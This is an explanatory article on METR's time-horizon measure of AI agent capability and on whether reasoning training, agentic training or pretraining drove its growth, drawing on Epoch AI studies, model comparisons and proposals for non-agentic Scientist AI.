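# Reasoning training or agentic training: what has lengthened the tasks AI agents can complete

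## What a time horizon measures and which kinds of training are compared

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by acting on a computer. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write the next command, until it finishes or its budget runs out. The length of the software tasks that agents can complete has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this growth with the time horizon, which is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

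Two kinds of training have expanded while the time horizon was growing. Both are forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training adjusts its parameters to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. Reasoning training uses problems with checkable answers, mostly mathematics and short programs, which the model solves in one long chain of thought (the text it writes while working towards an answer). Agentic training uses tasks in which the model takes many actions with tools and sees the result of each action before taking the next. It isn't obvious which of them has lengthened the time horizon. A model that reasons better may get through more steps because it makes fewer mistakes per step, or long tasks may need skills that training on mathematics can't teach, such as reading an error message and trying something else.

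### From human hours to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer at most 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, and take from one minute to 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

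METR then timed professionals in the relevant fields, with about five years' experience on average, as they did the tasks, for a total of 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. For 21 tasks the researchers had no human timings and estimated the length themselves. On the HCAST and research tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which also makes the models' horizons look shorter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the failures taken into account and got horizons 28 to 47% longer.

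Next come the models. Each one runs inside a harness, the program that gives it tools, feeds back results and runs the loop, and attempts every task about eight times (six in METR's more recent measurements). A scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, such as how much faster some code now runs, the pass mark is roughly human performance. METR fits a curve to the results for each model:

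p(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here t is the task's length in human time, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. Fitting the curve gives two numbers for each model, h and β. When a task's length t equals h, the inner bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

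Kwa and colleagues estimate that o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. They found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the ratio is five, o3 should succeed in 80% of attempts at 22-minute tasks. Because the curve is symmetrical in the logarithm of task length, o3 should also succeed in 20% of attempts at tasks of a little over nine hours. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all the horizons against release dates gives a doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

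METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried.

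Nearly all the tasks are software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times come from people new to the project. On a few of METR's internal code changes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A two-hour horizon therefore corresponds to work that would take a competent freelancer two hours on their first day.

A task can take a person all day because it needs many steps, or because one step is very hard to think of. David Rein, a co-author of the 2025 paper, told Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that METR is trying to measure the number of steps. It times people who already have the relevant expertise, to try to factor expertise out and get closer to the number of actions a task requires, and so to "something like agency". Rein was careful not to overstate how well this works. In one task Rein described, the agent must find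 two inputs that produce the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm, which in Rein's view depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions. A single horizon figure averages over all the tasks in a suite, so a suite with many tasks like that one would presumably favour reasoning training, while a suite full of debugging would favour agentic training.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. It finds that difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though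 both are tenfold increases.

Individual horizons are uncertain in other ways too. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, whereas the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Much of the error is common to all models. Kwa and colleagues point out, for example, that every model looks better if a suite happens to contain easy tasks. A ratio between two models' horizons on the same tasks is therefore more reliable than either horizon alone, and most of the evidence on training consists of such ratios.

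By 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the newest models. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, and in February METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even an enlarged suite as nearly saturated. From May the results page carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced a replacement suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That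 is about a tenfold increase per year, compared with a factor of 3.4 at the older doubling time of 207 days, which is an average over everything since 2019.

The new figure relies on the new suite's human times, which Faisal notes are mostly estimates. If these estimates are too high or too low by the same proportion for every task, only the level of the curve is wrong, but if the proportional error grows with task length, the doubling time is wrong too.

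### One task of each kind

In reasoning training, a model might be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. It is given only that question. In its chain of thought, it might first count 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of both, and calculate 333 + 200 − 66 = 467. It might then check this method on the numbers up to 15, where the method gives 7 but listing the numbers (3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12) gives only 6. The 66 numbers are in both counts and should be in neither, so the model subtracts 66 twice and gets 401.

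A program grades only the last line, giving 1 point if it matches the stored answer, 401, and 0 otherwise. Training makes the attempts that earned the point more likely. Over many problems, a habit such as trying a formula on a small case can become more common simply because it tends to come before right answers.

A task from METR's suite illustrates the kind used in agentic training, although METR uses it for testing, not training. The agent must write a Python script that converts files in JSON, a common text format for structured data, from one layout to another. It must infer the conversion rules from example files. The task takes a skilled person 56 minutes.

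After receiving the instructions, the model might first issue a command to list the files in the folder, which the harness runs before returning the list. The model opens a few examples, writes a script and runs it, but gets an error because some records lack a field that the script needs. It edits the script and runs it again. This time the script works, but its dates are formatted differently from those in the example, so the model edits and runs it once more. If a developer used such a task for training, a program would then run the finished script on files the model had never seen and give 1 point if the output matched the expected result. That single score would apply to the whole trajectory, which is the full record of the attempt, including the model's text, its actions, its mistakes and what the tools returned.

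In the arithmetic problem, the model itself writes everything it reads after the question. In the JSON task, much of what it reads comes from outside, and it cannot deduce the important parts. For example, it has to inspect the records to learn that some lack a field. Unlike a line of algebra, its actions can also cause permanent damage, such as when a careless command overwrites the example files.

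Still, the two kinds of training have much in common. An agent writes chains of thought between its actions, so better reasoning could help at every step. Both kinds use a verifiable reward, a training signal that a program computes by checking an answer or running tests, so both suit the same fields. Recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* observes that answers are easy to verify. Either kind of training would produce a fast-rising curve on software tasks.

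METR's remarks on the causes support both explanations. According to its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills for single steps, a weakness that agentic training seems suited to address. But Kwa and colleagues, who read samples of failed attempts by an older and a newer model, attribute the growth to greater reliability, adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Logical reasoning is the natural product of reasoning training, and tool use of agentic training. Adapting to mistakes could come from either, since the arithmetic and JSON examples both contain a corrected error.

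### Everything else that changes

Successive models differ in much more than these two kinds of training. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, comes before both, and developers keep enlarging and improving it. Pretraining can lengthen the horizon on its own. The horizon doubled nearly twelve times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes, and the early doublings came before either kind of training was in use.

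Developers may also train a model to imitate transcripts of successful agents before any reinforcement learning begins. This teaches the format of tool calls and the general pattern of an agent's work. It also makes the comparison much less clear, because a model described as having "reasoning training only" can already have been trained on thousands of these transcripts. Whether that counts as agentic training is partly a matter of definition. This section uses the narrower definition because it is more useful here. It counts training as agentic only if the model acts and sees the results of its own actions, which excludes imitation.

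The same model can also write a short or very long chain of thought before it acts, and a longer one may raise its success rate without further training. The harness can differ too, because METR picks one for each model using a small set of practice tasks. METR then adjusts the harness to remove spurious failures and checks afterwards that the model had a large enough token budget. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but when a newer model beats an older one, the newer model may have had a better-fitting harness.

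### Why the credit is hard to divide

Suppose someone trained the same model in four ways, kept all other inputs fixed and measured the time horizon each time. The figures are invented.

| | Without agentic training | With agentic training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without reasoning training | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| With reasoning training | 20 minutes | 80 minutes |

With both kinds of training, the horizon is eight times as long as with neither, which is three doublings. Reasoning training can correctly be credited with either one or two of them, depending on which kind of training comes first. If reasoning training comes first, it takes the horizon from 10 minutes to 20, which is one doubling, and agentic training then supplies the other two. If it comes last, it takes a model that already has agentic training from 20 minutes to 80, which is two doublings.

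A common solution is to average over the two orders, which credits each kind of training with 1.5 doublings. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint profit among partners. It is appealing because the shares add up to the total. But the shares don't measure the effect of adding or dropping one kind of training, which would never change the horizon by 1.5 doublings.

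If the two kinds of training had worked independently, each would have doubled the horizon with or without the other, and together they would have produced 40 minutes. The further doubling to 80 requires both. One possible reason is that a model that reasons well but has never practised with tools may fail to collect the facts it needs, while a model that has practised with tools but reasons badly may not know how to interpret the facts it collects. The effects of the two kinds of training could also overlap. If each alone gave 40 minutes and both together gave 80, whichever came first would be credited with two of the three doublings.

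Real evidence rarely covers all four cells. A developer that adopted reasoning training first and agentic training a year later would report time horizons of 10, 20 and then 80 minutes, and a reader comparing successive results would credit agentic training with two of the three doublings. An ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a training recipe and keeps the rest fixed, often starts from the complete recipe. Here, removing either kind of training would lower the time horizon by two doublings, so the two effects would add up to four doublings when the total is only three. Experiments that add one ingredient to a plain model would find one doubling for each and leave the third unexplained.

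The kinds of training also compare differently depending on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found a range of task lengths over which difficulty for the models barely rises, so a small gain in ability there lengthens the horizon a lot. The steps from 10 to 20 minutes lie inside that range, while most of the distance from 20 to 80 minutes lies beyond it. If improvement were measured by difficulty for the models instead of in doublings, the combination would account for almost all the improvement in this example, and either kind of training alone would account for very little.

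Pretraining, imitation of transcripts, thinking time and the harness bring the number of inputs to six. Even two settings for each would give 64 combinations, which would require training sixteen separate models and testing each with two amounts of thinking time and two harnesses. Nobody is likely to pay for that at the frontier. A good part of the evidence therefore comes from natural experiments, which compare models that happen to differ mainly in one respect, and the controlled experiments mostly use small models.

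### Proposals for reasoning without autonomy

Some safety researchers want the benefits of machine intelligence without machines that pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. The paper treats intelligence, meaning an understanding of the world, as separable from agency, the ability to change the world to achieve goals. A Scientist AI would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions and gives probabilities for its answers.

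Several features are meant to keep the system from becoming an agent. Its training objective does not depend on anything it does in the world. Users can also ask about an imagined setting in which the system does not exist or has no effect, so that its forecast cannot help bring about the event it predicts. Bengio and colleagues want such a system to assist human scientists, check the actions ordinary agents propose before the agents carry them out, and help with research on more capable AI. They claim that its probabilities would be enough for designing experiments, and that scientific discovery therefore does not need agents trained by reinforcement learning. For developers who build agents anyway, they list milder restraints, such as limiting how far ahead the system can plan.

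A model produced by reasoning training is not a Scientist AI. Reasoning training is a form of reinforcement learning, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) stresses that the Scientist AI proposal departs from the standard training recipe, although it keeps neural networks. Evidence about current recipes therefore can't confirm or refute the whole proposal, but it does bear on the assumption that it is possible to "channel capability growth into explanatory competence" and away from open-ended agency. If today's models become capable agents merely by becoming better at reasoning, that assumption looks less likely to hold, though it still could.

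A later paper on the framework, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), addresses the concern that a competitive system would have to run code and look things up. It proposes keeping the predictor non-agentic and having a separate scaffold operate the tools under explicit, audited criteria. The scaffold may use tools only where doing so makes the answer to the current question more accurate. The paper does not cover the design of a full agent. The scaffold is a kind of harness, and METR always tests a model together with its harness. Because the time horizon measures what a system can get done and not whether it has goals, a system built this way could in principle have a long time horizon even if its predictor had none.

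*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) makes a narrower argument than its title suggests. It concerns the use of a Scientist AI to filter prompts before they reach a more powerful agent. The paper's theorems imply that such a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. The paper also questions the point of using the untrusted agent at all if the Scientist AI is about as capable. This is a serious objection to the guardrail, but it leaves open whether training can produce strong reasoning with little autonomy.

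*From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that AI may reach superhuman performance without agency, but expects economic pressure to push developers towards autonomy anyway, because human oversight takes time and money. The technical question also matters here, because the strength of that pressure depends on how much extra work it takes to turn a good reasoner into a good agent.

If reasoning training explains most of the growth in time horizons, a developer who trained a model only on mathematics and short programs would produce a capable agent, even unintentionally, because anyone with access to the model could write the harness. Holding back agentic training would do little to prevent this, and results on reasoning problems would give early warning of autonomy.

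If agentic training explains most of the increase in time horizons, a strong reasoner without that training would still be limited to short tasks, useful for answering questions but unreliable on projects. The supply of training environments would then largely determine how fast autonomy increases, and anyone who wanted to speed that up or slow it down would have to start with that supply.

A large combined effect, as in the table, would make restraint harder to sustain. Withholding agentic training would work, in that it would keep the reasoner at 20 minutes. But agentic training would double the reasoner's time horizon twice and a weaker model's only once, so developers would be more tempted to add it as reasoning improved. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the original developer would not control that decision. Pretraining and better harnesses may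 also account for most of the increase in time horizons, in which case holding back either kind of reinforcement learning would change the trend less than people on both sides of the argument expect.

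## The 2024 speed-up and the arrival of reasoning models

Since 2024, time horizons have doubled faster than the long-run rate of about once every seven months. METR noted in 2025 that the time horizons of the newest models seemed to be doubling faster, but it had data on only six of those models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, uses METR's enlarged task suite and estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months since 2024.

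In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which is a model given reasoning training so that it writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The full version, o1, did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on hard science and mathematics questions, and Epoch AI points out that this took OpenAI little additional training computation. Reasoning training is an obvious candidate for the cause of the speed-up because it was new and brought large gains at about the right time.

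### Epoch AI's test of eight growth curves

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, made the case for reasoning models in its April 2026 study of whether capabilities had accelerated. It used four measures. One is METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling gives a straight line. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For the study, Epoch AI also built an index from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. The mathematics index relies on a formula from the statistics of school tests:

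p(success) = σ( a × (θ − b) )

Here θ is a model's ability, b is a question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting the formula to a table of successes and failures estimates every model's ability, even if the models answered different questions.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest is a single straight line. Another consists of two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. A third is a straight line that can change slope once, at whatever date best fits the data. The other five bend upwards smoothly, and the steepest is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

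A more flexible curve usually fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the releases up to some date, predicted the next six months, then added one release and repeated. It also prepared four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the numbered releases of three large companies, and checked whether leaving out any single model changed which curve predicted best.

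For the time horizon, the ECI and the mathematics index, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In Epoch AI's more recent ECI scores, the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 and the best model without reasoning scored 135.2. At 6 points a year, models without reasoning would take about 15 months to close that 7.5-point gap.

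The study's evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than its evidence about the cause. Several of the smooth curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. No reasoning models existed yet in the earliest rounds of the test, so the advantage of the separate line for reasoning models comes only from the later rounds.

Epoch AI also warns that its two groups of models differ in more than one way. Within a few months, developers began to use more computation for each answer, did more reinforcement learning and released models that write out their reasoning. The label "reasoning model" covers all three changes. More reinforcement learning could mean more reasoning training or more agentic training, so even a perfect division into two trend lines would not show which kind of training caused the speed-up.

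### A bend before o1-preview

If reasoning models caused the faster trend, the trend shouldn't have changed before they existed. One forum analyst fitted two connected straight lines to METR's data on record-setting models, and the slope changed in February or March 2024, about half a year before o1-preview. In this fit, several models that don't write a long chain of thought fall on the faster line.

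A commenter who had researched this kind of fit replied that hinge points are unstable and bet that this one would move by several months if the analyst left some models out. When the analyst repeatedly dropped models at random, the median hinge was in late April 2024, and the middle half of the results ran from late February to early May. A few went back as far as the start of 2023, but 95% of all results came no later than around May 11, 2024. GPT-4o was released on May 13, so one or two models may determine where the hinge falls.

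The fitted hinge is also likely to come too early, because its two lines have to meet and so can't represent a jump. Suppose that scores jump by J points in September 2024 and afterwards rise by c points a year more than before. The steeper line, extended backwards, meets the old one J/c years before the jump, and the fitted hinge will tend to land between that crossing and September. On the ECI, o1-mini (a smaller model released with o1-preview) scored 136.6, and the best model without reasoning that month scored 132.7, so J is about 4. The slopes are 14 and 6 points a year, so c is 8 and the lines cross about half a year before September, in March 2024.

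An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024 and the time horizon's to October 2024. Given the arithmetic above, the April date is compatible with a real change in September, and the forum analyst's breakpoint doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause of the speed-up.

Models without reasoning also sped up, which counts against reasoning training as the full explanation for the acceleration. In Epoch AI's scores, the best of them gained 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then 11.1 points over the next twelve months, including 6.2 by the end of September 2024. Their average of 6 points a year hides this change, and the later pace isn't far below the reasoning models' 14 points a year. The early scores are uncertain by about four points in either direction, so the flat year may be partly due to measurement error. If the flat year is real, part of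 the acceleration doesn't need long chains of thought.

Commenters on the forum analysis suggested that developers were already using reinforcement learning on code, with verifiable rewards, before they trained models to reason at length. They pointed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in June 2024, which was surprisingly good at software engineering. The training methods are undisclosed, so this is a guess, but a plausible one. Better pretraining data could have had a similar effect. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on the public data and public recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made pretraining 12 times more efficient, while better model designs had made it only 3.7 times more efficient. They measured these gains mostly with fairly easy multiple-choice questions.

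The forum analyst later fitted separate lines to the models with and without long chains of thought, this time including models that had set no record. The analyst took the result as good evidence for the reasoning explanation after all, but acknowledged that developers might have started spending heavily on reinforcement learning at the same time.

### Could the scale have produced the speed-up?

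Growth in the time horizon could in principle speed up even if ability kept growing at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for models is nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, so models whose ability rises steadily should cross that range quickly. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and by April 2025 o3 was well past 30 minutes, so the crossing would have come at about the time of the reported speed-up.

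Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis suggests that the flat range explains little of METR's curve. The re-analysis gives each model an ability score as well as a time horizon. Rescaled into minutes, the ability scores almost matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). The re-analysis's own horizons, which account for the flat range, matched less closely. METR's method draws a straight line through the flat range and uses a model's results on every task, including those far from its horizon. The published horizons therefore behave much like a measure of ability, and the speed-up in them is mostly a speed-up in ability. A flat range would also produce only one period of rapid growth, so it can't explain why horizons kept doubling every few months after they passed 30 minutes.

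The flat range affects the apparent date of the break more. Nguyen and Fithian's method substantially changed the horizon estimates for six models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Estimates for GPT-4-era models were the most affected, and dating the break to early 2024 depends heavily on those models.

Other corrections are too small to matter much here. No variation in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, so the gap between doubling times of seven months and three and a half months remains almost the same. The reanalysis also identifies one bias that only METR has the data to test. If METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, the listed times for those tasks are too short, and the true growth is faster than the published figure. METR (2026) reported that correcting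 a modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly one month of progress at the recent pace.

The shape of the growth is much less certain than the fact that it sped up. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concludes that several growth curves are consistent with METR's results, much as Epoch AI found with its smooth curves. The trend also depends on the success rate chosen. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that the 80% horizon stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. This looks like a large one-off gain. The post predicted that the 50% horizon would also slow down, in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of training budgets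 and could no longer grow so fast. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have. The slowdown hadn't come by November 2026, when Faisal put the doubling time at 3.6 months, although that figure comes from METR's new suite, whose task lengths are mostly estimated.

### Speed-ups on tests without tools

On WeirdML, Epoch AI found no acceleration. One straight line predicted the scores better than any of the other seven curves, including the pair of lines for models with and without reasoning. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions, which would explain why progress continued at the old rate. It adds that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Only a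 large change in slope would show up with so little earlier data, so the result is weak evidence that nothing changed.

If the exception is real, it counts against the idea that reasoning training makes models better at everything. A model that thinks more carefully before writing code should also do better on an unfamiliar machine-learning problem, especially when it has few attempts. The lack of tools can't fully explain the exception, because most mathematics questions don't need tools either, and the mathematics index still sped up.

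Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, studied another test without tools. They had begun with METR's data, where models released since September 2024 seem to have gained most on the longer tasks. They found that a steady rise in a single ability reproduces most of that pattern, because newer models already succeed at nearly all the short tasks and can improve mainly on the long ones. They couldn't tell from METR's data whether newer models had made any further gains on long tasks beyond this effect, because those models had usually also run in newer harnesses.

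LiveCodeBench avoids the difficulty. It consists of competitive programming problems that a model answers directly, with no harness, and people labelled the problems easy, medium or hard before any model attempted them. Meng and colleagues used results for 66 models on 1,055 problems. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then used that fixed estimate to predict its results on the hard ones. Models released since September 2024, especially the strongest reasoning models, did better on the hard problems than their ability predicted. Under the most cautious assumption, the gain was 0.40 on the logistic scale, which is enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%.

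This is evidence that something about the newer models helps with hard problems in particular, and the harness can't explain the improvement. Meng and colleagues are cautious about what the result implies for agents, because the hard problems need only short reasoning, not long autonomous work, and the analysis doesn't separate reasoning training from the other changes of the period. Competitive programming also closely resembles the problems developers use for reasoning training. Together with the results from the mathematics index and WeirdML, this fits a pattern in which models improve fastest on the kinds of problem they trained on. If that pattern holds generally, training on software tasks would explain more of the speed-up in METR's software tasks than the timing of reasoning models' arrival suggests.

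### Pretraining as a rival cause

Faster progress in pretraining could lift every measure at once. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most of the other methods used in AI are "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining produces. The essay includes OpenAI's perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss.

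Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

A break in February 2026 comes too late to explain a speed-up in 2024. OpenAI's figures make pretraining a less likely cause of the earlier break, at least at OpenAI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so the comparison holds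 pretraining roughly fixed, which none of the trend lines do. It doesn't separate the effects of reasoning training, agentic training and the longer thinking that o3 does before it answers.

OpenAI's slow progress before 2026 may not have been typical of the industry. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then put two years of accumulated research into a single model, code-named Spud, in about March 2026. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up. This explanation is also consistent with better pretraining at other companies in 2024, which could be why progress in models without reasoning sped up that year.

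It isn't clear that the faster pretraining has made capabilities grow faster either. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note, neither the ECI nor another capability index called MCI shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text. A model could then be much better at predicting the next word and still gain less than expected from having thousands of words to think in. If METR is right, changes in pretraining and reasoning training can partly hide each other in an index, so a smooth trend doesn't rule out either change.

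### What the date of a break can attribute

The pretraining gains of 2026 didn't cause the 2024 speed-up, because they came after it. Reasoning models could have caused it only if the trend changed in September 2024 or later, or if a jump in the data made the fitted change in slope appear earlier than it was. The timing of the speed-up can't distinguish between extra thinking time, reasoning training and the first large-scale agentic training, because all three arrived within the same few months and would bend the curve in the same place.

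Comparing companies that adopted a method at different times is more informative than looking at the industry's overall record. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in 2026 that the 2024 speed-up was really a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models set most of the records at the time. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast.

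Anthropic's best score from Epoch AI rose about 12 points a year between July 2023 and September 2025, from 119.5 to 146.9, and then about 22 points a year to reach 162.5 by June 2026. Anthropic had released a model with long reasoning in February 2025, well before the faster period began, so having a reasoning model wasn't enough to make its scores rise faster.

nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning simply reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. That would explain why each company sped up once, by about the same factor. The more common explanation of Anthropic's break is that coding agents had begun to help with AI research, which nobody proposed for the break of 2024, when agents were much weaker. Anthropic could also have scaled up agentic training in late 2025, and its ECI scores would look the same.

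## Frontier releases with different training emphases

If one model is better at mathematics and another, released within a few months of it, finishes longer tasks, their training must have favoured different abilities. Comparing such pairs is more precise than comparing whole companies. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models closed, so outsiders have only METR's measurements and a few remarks by the developers as evidence.

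Both horizons in a pair must come from the same version of METR's task suite. In January 2026 METR moved to an enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. Growth since 2023 also looked faster on the new suite, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4

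METR's estimates for the leading models of mid-2025 all come from the original suite. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, listed several of them when GPT-5 came out.

| Model | Developer | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | about 39 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | about 80 minutes | 20 minutes |
| o3 | OpenAI | 92 minutes | 20 minutes |
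| Grok 4 | xAI | 110 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 137 minutes | 25 minutes |

(Kwa and colleagues' paper gives o3 110 minutes, which is another reason to compare only figures from a single set.)

Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong in mathematics, yet o3's horizon was 2.4 times as long as Gemini's, and Claude Opus 4's was about twice as long. All three models can write a long chain of thought before they answer, so the gap isn't due to Gemini lacking reasoning training. If agents mostly needed skill at mathematics problems, Gemini's horizon should have been closer to the other two. The obvious guess is that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models more on using tools.

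It remains a guess, partly because the gap is not much bigger than the measurement error. METR (2026) estimates the error on a single horizon at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and only slightly less when comparing two models. A harness poorly suited to Gemini could also have reduced its successes. Even if the measured gap is accurate, Gemini and o3 are only one and a quarter doublings apart. When horizons double every four or five months, that is about half a year of progress, so whatever Gemini lacked, its developer could have been only a few months behind.

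The gaps between models also depend on the success rate used. At 80%, o3 and Claude Opus 4 tied. GPT-5's horizon was 49% longer than o3's at the 50% rate but only 25% longer at 80%.

### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, three months after GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it had trained for long coding sessions. METR evaluated the model before its release (*November 2025 progress report*, 2025). Among closed models, this pair comes closest to an experiment in adding agentic training, because the same company released both a few months apart.

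Codex-Max's time horizon was about one doubling longer than GPT-5's at the very most. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, names Claude Opus 4.5 as the model with the longest measured horizon in mid-January 2026, so Codex-Max fell short of Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite. Three months of ordinary progress would have produced over half a doubling anyway. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out at about the same time as Codex-Max, isn't a specialised coding model, but Anthropic may have given it just as much practice with tools, since a product name reveals little about a training mix.

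### Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

The next jump was much larger. Cotra, who works at METR, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12 hours. That is one and a quarter doublings, compared with the little over half a doubling that would be normal for that period.

METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. It overlaps widely with the interval for Opus 4.5, which was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes on the original suite. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein stressing that the measurement was "extremely noisy". To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. The suite had 19 tasks that would take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

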